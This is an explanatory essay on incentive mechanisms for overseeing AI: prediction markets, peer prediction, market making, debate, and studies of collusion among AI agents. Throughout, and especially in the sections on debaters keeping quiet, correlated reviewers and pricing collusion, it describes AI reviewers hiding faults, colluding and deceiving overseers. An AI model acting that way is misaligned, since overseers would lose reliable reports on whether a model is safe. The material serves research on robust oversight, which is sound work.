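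Like any judge, an AI panel that settles contracts can make errors, and traders could try to exploit them. For example, if traders knew which reports the panel would read, they might publish misleading ones.

### Markets that guide a decision

A company could also use markets to choose between actions. In a conditional market, traders could bet on whether a serious incident will occur if the company releases the model, with all trades refunded if the company doesn't release it. The price would estimate the chance of an incident given a release. Hanson showed that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule that lets people bet on an incident given a release without changing the market's probability of a release.

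Prices in such a market can reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose a company brings in outside auditors only when it is already worried about a model. Incidents will then be more common after audits, and traders will correctly price them as more likely when there is an audit. If the company used those prices to decide whether audits were worthwhile, it would wrongly conclude that audits cause incidents.

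The same error can make a release look too safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. If the company releases it, a dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing an incident and a safe one has a 2% chance. Traders know that the company plans one more test, after which it will release a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A released model therefore has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the right price for the contract is

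0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

The company's managers might see this price, decide that release is safe enough, and skip the test. But without the test, the chance of an incident is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

The traders correctly priced the risk of a model that the company had tested and then decided to release, but the managers wanted to know what would happen if they released this model now.

The company could remove the distortion by running the test first and showing traders the result before the market closes, as long as it then bases its decision only on information the traders have. It could also promise to decide by lottery in a small share of cases and cancel the trades in the rest. A release chosen by lottery gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, so traders would price the contract at 21%. A company could accept a lottery for choosing between two monitoring tools,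 but here it would have to be willing to release a model it believed was dangerous.

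## How can honest answers be rewarded when the truth is never revealed?

Markets and scoring rules can reward accurate answers only once the outcome is known, and many safety questions don't produce an outcome in time. Economists have therefore looked for ways to pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's.

Paying two reviewers whenever they agree encourages them to hide unusual findings. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and each reviewer runs a separate test that gives the right result 80% of the time. Each test gives a warning 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and both give one 10% of the time (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²). A reviewer who gets a warning has only a 0.10/0.26 = 38% chance that her colleague got one too, so she is more likely to be paid if she says that she found nothing.

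### Predicting another reviewer's report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better scheme, called peer prediction, in 2005. The organiser turns each reviewer's report into a forecast of what the other will report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a reported warning becomes a 38% forecast that the colleague will also report one, and "nothing found" becomes a 22% forecast. If the colleague is honest, 38% is exactly what a reviewer with a warning believes. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is

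0.385 ln(0.385) + 0.615 ln(0.615) = −0.67 if she reports the warning

0.385 ln(0.216) + 0.615 ln(0.784) = −0.74 if she hides it

Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone. But both reviewers always reporting "nothing found" is also an equilibrium. Each then scores ln(0.784) = −0.24, and one who reported a warning instead would score −0.49. Honest reviewers average −0.56, so both score higher by always reporting "nothing found", and they don't have to run a test.

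Srinivasan, Karger and Chen explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) that most remedies need many similar questions. An organiser could, for example, pay reviewers according to how much more often they agree about the same model than about different models. Reviewers who always say "nothing found" agree equally often in both cases and earn nothing. Honest reviewers in the example agree 68% of the time about the same model and 61.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn a little. This method doesn't help a company that has to decide on a single, unusual release.

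### Answers that are more popular than expected

The original scheme has another drawback, which is that the organiser must know figures such as the 10% and the 80% in advance. Dražen Prelec removed this requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser scores the predictions for accuracy and adds a score for the answer itself:

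ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

People earn this second score by giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In a large group of reviewers like those above, someone with a warning expects 38% of the others to have one. Those without a warning predict only 22%, so the group's average prediction must lie between 22% and 38%. The reviewer with a warning therefore expects warnings to be more common than predicted, and reporting hers should raise her score. By the same reasoning, someone without a warning expects "nothing found" to be more common than predicted.

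The same comparison can pick out the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew it as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would. "Yes" is then less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular (35% against 25%), so the rule picks "no", the "surprisingly popular" answer.

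The rule rests on a comparison of two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say yes. It is not, so only 60% do. People who know these figures but are unsure which world they live in will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, below nearly every prediction, which shows that "no" is correct.

Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict what others will say. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions to prove this. On both, two thirds of ideally rational people answer yes with 67% confidence, and one third answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. People's predictions do distinguish the questions, since they expect 81% to say yes to the first and 42% to the second.

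Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. Compared with a majority vote, it reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

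The art questions show how a majority can do much worse than its members. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so a vote counted that shared knowledge many times. The rule in effect accepted the higher price once about 25% of the panel had voted for it.

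In theory, with many ideal respondents, the rule always picks the answer that best fits their evidence, though that answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The rule can also fail when real people predict each other's answers badly. If 90% correctly call a model safe but the group predicted that 95% would, the rule picks "unsafe". In a small panel, one vote can also reverse the result. In the invented case, three of the five reviewers (60%) accept the safety report. If they predicted 70% on average, the rule rejects the report, but if a fourth reviewer accepted and the predictions stayed the same, the rule would approve it.

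A dishonest reviewer can also help an answer win by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with truth-serum payments, but money may not deter an AI reviewer that cares more about getting the model released.

### Settling a market on its last trader

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that settles without an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's forecast then stands in for the truth. If that forecast is *r*, a trader who moved the market's probability from *p* to *q* earns

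*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

A trader who raises the probability of an incident from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last trader says 80%, but loses 0.17 if the last trader says 40%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything because nobody moves the market, so this uninformative equilibrium no longer pays better than honesty.

A trader could influence the forecast that determines their own pay. The formula pays best when a trader and the last trader are both nearly certain, so someone who believes 70% might say 90% in the hope of persuading later traders. Hiding the earlier forecasts from the last trader would not solve this, because traders would then shift their answers towards what an uninformed person would guess.

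The last trader must therefore know a great deal that the earlier one does not. The last trader needs to see the earlier forecasts and have *k* further pieces of evidence, which normally come from the forecasts made in between. As *k* grows, this evidence outweighs anything the earlier trader said. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee because too little evidence arrives after their forecasts for this to work.

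The weaker the evidence, the larger *k* must be. Suppose each trader has a separate test that is right 80% of the time. Under a bound that Srinivasan and colleagues proved, 21 such tests guarantee that, whatever a trader reports, they will expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their honest belief. If the tests are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149 tests. With 21 traders on the flat fee and an average of 20 others, the market would close after each forecast with probability 1/41, and each trader would have about a 60% chance of being paid for accuracy.

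These results assume perfectly rational traders who share a prior. They also assume that the traders' evidence is independent given the truth, so one test's mistake does not help predict another's. The paper contains no experiments but calls for them.

### Predicting what a person will come to believe

A market of this kind needs many traders with evidence of their own. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a training method that borrows the idea of a market price but needs only two AI models and a person. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

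1. One model, the predictor, states the probability that the person will answer yes after hearing all the arguments.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.
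5. The training software rewards the predictor for how closely each prediction matched the person's final view, and the adversary for how far each argument moved the next prediction.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 90% chance that the person will accept a safety report. The adversary points out that the model could have recognised the tests, and the prediction falls to 60%, which earns the adversary 30 points. After enough training, the predictor should account for this objection and predict 60% from the start. In the market analogy, its prediction would then be a price that already reflects all the arguments, so none of them can move it. A developer would then discard the adversary and use the predictor's first answer.

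The adversary must optimise only for its current argument, a property that AI safety researchers call myopia. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. It could also mislead first and correct itself later. For example, moving the prediction from 90% to 40% and then back up to 60% would earn 50 + 20 = 70 points, compared with 30 for going straight to 60%. Hubinger hopes that developers will find it easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

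The method aims at what a person would believe after hearing every argument, and that belief may still be false. Hubinger accepts that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, which is also a risk in debate. He suggests letting the adversary question and inspect saved copies of itself to expose its earlier lies.

The person also has to do more work than a judge in a debate. One commenter on the post imagined a person who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. A debate over 1,000 numbers would take only about ten steps, because each step halves the list, as in the example of counting primes. With market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list and would need to see nearly 1,000 additions. Hubinger later let the adversary ask the predictor other questions, so that it could cite the predictor's totals for the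 two halves in its argument. This shortens the work if each cited answer rests on a simpler one, down to answers the person can check. On less orderly questions, two wrong answers could support each other.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on 16 models. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, a second copy argued for changing it, and the first copy answered again. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the last answer with the first on five sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

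The Qwen3 models gained most, with average improvements of 6 to 10 percentage points on every set. Average changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 1 to a gain of 5 for the Llama models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 comparisons. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell on four of the five sets.

These results provide little evidence about the incentives in the original proposal. The first copy gave its own opinion instead of predicting a person's, and the researchers prompted the models without training them on the rewards. The final answer also used much more computation than the first, which may explain some of the gain. Gho and colleagues note that they assumed good faith and did not test the method on a deceptive model.

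### Paying for information that survives scrutiny

Market making in its simplest form produces a probability, but a company may want advice, such as which test to run next. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to any decision that information could improve.

People who judge information straight after receiving it can reward the wrong things. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays for how much they think their forecast has improved, measured by the logarithmic scoring rule, the first fact alone is worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04, so a seller who knows both will keep the second secret.

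One solution is to let the buyer purchase information about the information on offer, then information about that, down to a fixed depth. An AI agent inspects each offer and decides whether to pay for it, since a person who had already read it would have no reason to pay. The agent must remember what it learns. In one example, it is choosing between rice and legumes and learns that raw legumes are toxic. It then learns from a later offer that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used that fact only to evaluate the warning and then forgot it, it would choose rice and miss the better meal.

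For training AI systems, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different version. Copies of one model take turns sending messages to a person making a decision, until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding another. Once the person has all the information, they judge how much each message improved the decision they would have made when it arrived. The copy's reward is that improvement minus the cost of the message. A misleading first message should therefore earn a poor reward, because the next copy is rewarded for exposing it. In equilibrium, the first copy sends the most valuable message that can withstand such challenges, and the others stay silent. The number of copies must be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

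The mechanism can still suppress the truth when defending it takes a lot of work. In the invented case, a copy might know that the new model is dangerous. A second copy could reply in one sentence that the failed test was a software glitch, and disproving this might mean taking the reviewers through a thousand pages of logs. If that takes more effort than it is worth, the first copy will lose by sending its warning, so it says nothing. The researchers built a working server for buying and selling information, but they did not measure whether either version leads to better decisions.

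### Peer prediction among language models

Tests of peer prediction on people have been few and their results mixed, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ran the main recent test on language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question at length. A separate and usually much smaller model, which the researchers call the expert, calculates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's:

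score = log *p*(answer B, given answer A) − log *p*(answer B)

Participant A earns this score, which is higher when A's answer makes B's easier to predict. The expert never has to decide which answer is right. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict others' mistakes, but someone who is confused cannot predict a better-informed answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

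In another test, the expert scored an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. When both were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest one the higher score 78.5% of the time. In a wider set of tests, ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it has just read because it cannot solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score.

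Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, but the pattern also held for one that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, which makes the result more convincing. Detecting mistakes is harder than detecting deception, though. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

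| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers. A company that did this would have to assume that the best expert for those questions was also the best for questions whose answers nobody can check. The deception test casts some doubt on that assumption, because an expert with 3 billion parameters favoured the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B only 44.3% of the time, although both smaller and larger experts did well.

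The correlation between score and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged the results for each subject, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether a safety test was realistic may have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

Whether the method rewards honesty also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers usually still scored better.

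The theory assumes that everyone, including the expert, shares a prior. Qiu and colleagues proved that a large and varied pool of participants and experts can make up for differences in priors, but the pool may have to be very large. For example, if a question has four options, beliefs about an answer differ between parties by at most a factor of 2.7, and learning one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor, their formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

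### When reviewers have learned from the same sources

All these schemes reward people for telling others something about the truth, and they work because the truth is the main thing the reviewers' evidence has in common. But AI models trained on much the same text also share other things, including false beliefs and preferences for certain styles of writing.

Suppose the chance of a fault is 50% and two AI reviewers each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. If they report their results honestly, they agree 68% of the time, and the formula that Qiu and colleagues use gives each an average reward of 0.07. But both may instead judge the safety report by how polished it looks. If half of all reports look polished and both reviewers approve exactly those, each reviewer's answer perfectly predicts the other's, and each gets an average reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about ten times as much,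 without running a test.

This harm can occur even if no reviewer cheats. If every model has learned the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, each can sincerely report what the theory implies, and peer prediction will reward them all. The surprisingly popular rule can't correct the error either, because no informed minority exists. In a self-resolving market, the last trader was supposed to have 21 separate pieces of evidence, but would instead have many versions of the same one. AI juries make correlated errors, which suggests that this risk is real.

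A company could restore some independence by giving each reviewer different evidence, such as the logs of a separate test, although the reviewers might still misread it in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention that an organiser with enough trusted people could put them at the end of the market. If those people had investigated the model themselves, the AI traders would earn most by predicting what a careful investigation would find, but the traders' pay would be only as reliable as the investigators.

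## What happens when the agents have aims of their own or act together?

Debate works only if each debater wants to win. A prediction market works only if its traders care more about profit than about moving the price to a particular level. Extra reviewers add extra checks only if they do not coordinate. Schemes that pay reviewers when no correct answer is known work only if each reviewer expects the others to be honest. A developer can choose what to reward an AI system for in training but cannot yet confirm what the system has come to want. In the invented case, all three AI reviewers might want the new model released.

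### Why two debaters might keep quiet

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate whether a company should release its model now or after a small change. Both know that the safety tests were invalid, so neither answer is safe. If either debater reveals this, the company cancels the release. If only one reveals it, that debater wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and each debater also values a release at 2 points.

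| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice −1, Bob 1 |
| Alice reveals the fault | Alice 1, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Alice expects Bob to keep quiet, she gets 2 points by keeping quiet too and only 1 by revealing the fault. Bob is in the same position. They can settle on silence without exchanging a message, and the judge hears what sounds like an ordinary argument about timing. But if each expects the other to reveal the fault, both will reveal it.

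Now suppose a release is worth only half a point to each of them. In a single debate, both would reveal the fault, because that pays better whatever the other does. Repeated debates can change this. Suppose that after each debate there is a probability δ of another, and that each debater keeps quiet until the other speaks up, then reveals every fault from then on. Keeping quiet is worth

0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − δ)

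points in total, while speaking up is worth 1 point once and nothing afterwards. Silence pays better when δ is above one half. When δ is 90%, silence is worth 5 points.

Copies of one model might not need the repetition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near-copy of itself should assume the copy will choose as it does. They discuss this reasoning as a way for AI agents to avoid conflict, but it could also lead two debaters to keep quiet.

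All of this requires the debaters to care about something besides winning. If they wanted only to win, one side's gain would be the other's loss, so no pact could benefit both.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates three ways groups of AI agents can fail. One is miscoordination, when agents share an aim but choose incompatible actions. In one test, the researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

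Conflict occurs when agents with different aims end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models used up the resource in nearly half of the runs.

Collusion is cooperation that somebody else has good reason not to want. The word usually implies a secret agreement, but AI agents may collude without any identifiable intent, and some forms of collusion may not break any existing law.

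A review panel could fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Two honest reviewers might each assume the other had read the test logs. Reviewers competing for the human experts' time might send so many objections that nobody could read them all. Or the reviewers might all stay silent about a fault because they want the release. Letting reviewers talk to each other could solve the miscoordination but make the collusion worse. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, while conflict and collusion could become more harmful.

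### Competing for a user's trust

Conflicting aims can also protect the person asking for advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor consulting AI systems that each favour one company's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, each right for half the patients. The doctor values prescribing the right drug at 60 points out of 100 and the wrong one at 40. Each AI adviser scores her choice as she does, but adds 40 points for its own company's drug and subtracts 40 for the rival's.

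| Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to adviser A | Value to adviser B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, correctly | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Drug A, wrongly | 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Drug B, correctly | 60 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Drug B, wrongly | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

With no competitor, adviser A would recommend drug A to everyone. The doctor would average 50 points, adviser A 90 and adviser B 10. But suppose the doctor tests both advisers first, then relies on whichever helps her patients more. Adviser B can win her over by recommending drug A to some of the patients who need it, which still leaves B far better off than before. Adviser A can then respond with recommendations that are more honest than B's.

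This competition stops only when the doctor gets completely honest advice. As long as she averages less than 60, at least one adviser does too, because her value is the average of theirs. That adviser would gain by offering completely honest advice, since the doctor would choose it and everyone would then average 60. A secret pact could not leave both advisers better off either, because if both averaged more than 60, the doctor would too, and 60 is the most she can get.

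The general condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's:

|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are its values to the first two advisers, and *c* is a constant. All values lie between 0 and 1, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the condition must hold for every action in every situation. In the example, both weights are one half and ε is zero. Collina and colleagues prove that, at any equilibrium, a user who picks the best single adviser does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned one, even if she does not know the weights. The same bound applies if she consults all the advisers at once, provided a single aligned adviser could lead her to the best action.

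The researchers checked this by calculating the equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second adviser often helped considerably. The calculations assumed ideal players, and the researchers did not test any AI models.

They also tested whether suitable mixes of aims exist. GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under one set of instructions, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings, representing the advisers. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For film ratings, with real viewers' average scores as the user's values, the reduction was about 71%. In opinion polls, mixes of nine models' answers came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's answers did.

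### When every adviser leans the same way

In the film test, a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser. The advisers probably shared a bias, because if their estimates had been centred on the viewers' ratings with independent errors, an average of 100 advisers should have been much more accurate than any one of them. Choosing the weights carefully corrected much of the shared bias, but only because some advisers were less biased than others or biased in different ways.

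No choice of weights can correct a lean that every adviser shares equally. If every AI adviser in the invented case adds 40 points for a release and subtracts 40 for a delay, every mix has the same lean and ε is 0.4. The guarantee therefore allows the company to lose as much as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold if developers try to match their models to the user's values and make random errors, because the errors would average out over many models. But developers train on similar text and use similar methods, so their models may err in the same direction, just as AI judges often make the same mistakes. Developers may also share interests of their own. For example, all of them might profit if people relied more on AI advice.

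The user must also be able to tell whose advice is best, which is difficult on questions that are never resolved. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, and that even finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard.

### Coordination without an agreement

Competing sellers are a familiar example of agents with a shared interest, since they all gain from high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was an AI system. The agents could not send each other messages.

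The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, along with two theoretical benchmarks. Each unit costs 1 to make.

| Setting | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reminder | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One owner controlling both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

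Without the reminder, a sentence that any business might include or omit, GPT-4 agents charged customers even higher prices and earned close to the maximum joint profit.

Each firm could gain by undercutting the other for one round, but would lose from a lasting price war. If both charged 1.92, a firm that dropped to 1.65 would earn about 41 in that round instead of 34. If its rival then charged competitive prices from that point on, the firm would earn only 22 in each later round. Consistent with this, the agents on average answered a price cut with a cut of their own that faded over several rounds. To test whether concern about price wars affected the agents' pricing, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

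AI agents can also coordinate by dividing up markets, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several goods to supply. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where the spread of pricing software raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. They read this as strong evidence of collusion, although we can't tell from higher margins alone how the software produced them.

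Trading programs can do something similar. This makes prices less informative, which matters for prediction markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two programs that knew an asset's true value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. Other simulated traders placed random orders, and a market maker set the price from the total. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions and ended each session once neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

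The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing. In the underlying theory, two fully cooperating traders each place an order three quarters the size of a competitive one. If the market maker responds to orders the same way in both cases, the price moves on average half way to the true value instead of two thirds, and each trader earns 12.5% more.

When there was little random trading and many investors paid no attention to the asset's value, the programs learned a kind of threat. If the price strayed too far from its usual level, both traded aggressively, which reduced their profits. In other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive strategy did very badly by chance, a program stopped using it and so never corrected its low estimate of the strategy. If a strategy did well by chance, the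 program kept using it long enough to correct the estimate.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to calling this collusion because Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but a company relying on the price lacks the information either way. Language models that trade may also withhold information without a joint plan, and by one measure they did so in 99% of Galanis's markets.

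This doesn't show that debaters would collude, because sellers' interests partly overlap, whereas a debate rewards one side at the other's expense. Reviewers paid for predicting one another's answers are more like the sellers, since they can all earn more by giving the same uninformative answer.

The pricing agents and trading programs coordinated without sending messages, so cutting off communication would not have stopped them from coordinating. Keeping agents apart can also be hard. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

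### Restoring independence

Using models from different developers makes it less likely that every reviewer has the same hidden aim. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two agents had different instructions, but both agents ran on GPT-4. They later found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models, so mixing developers might not remove it.

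Hammond and colleagues cite experiments by Abada and Lambin that reduced collusion among simple pricing programs by making them learn separately or by intervening while they learned. Dou and colleagues gave their traders identical learning algorithms. They say this made collusion easier but was not essential to it.

A company could also change a debater's opponent each time and erase its memory. This would weaken any silence that depended on future debates, but it would not affect debaters who wanted a release more than they wanted to win. Telling agents to care less about the future is not enough either. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to do this, its prices hardly changed and its notes mentioned price wars more often.

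Giving the debaters rewards that truly conflict addresses the motive more directly. In the table for Alice and Bob, raising the prize for winning from 1 point to 3 would make revealing the fault worth more than staying silent, which earns 2 points. But the company would have to know how much the debaters valued a release, and a large prize for finding faults also encourages debaters to invent them.

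There is limited evidence that emphasising victory can help keep agents competing. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. When the instructions reminded agents that low bids leave more profit, they often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When the instructions reminded them that high bids win more auctions, they bid close to the full value and averaged 0.6%. The researchers changed only the instructions, so they did not test the effect of different rewards in training.

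Human members are useful because they did not share the AI reviewers' training. A single person can report a fault that all the AI reviewers would have kept quiet about. But that person has to find the fault, and the panel exists because people cannot check the work alone. A human expert who relies on the AI reviewers to choose which logs to read may never see the one that shows the fault. The expert would need direct access to the evidence and no stake in the release.

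Hammond and colleagues found in early 2025 that researchers had tested remedies for AI collusion only in a narrow range of economic settings, and they called for tests of which oversight methods still work when AI systems collude. A company could start by planting known faults in some of its safety reports and counting how many each reviewer mentions. If the count was low, the company would know there was a problem but not whether the reviewers had missed the faults or hidden them. A high count would be less reassuring if the reviewers could recognise the planted faults, because they might report only those.
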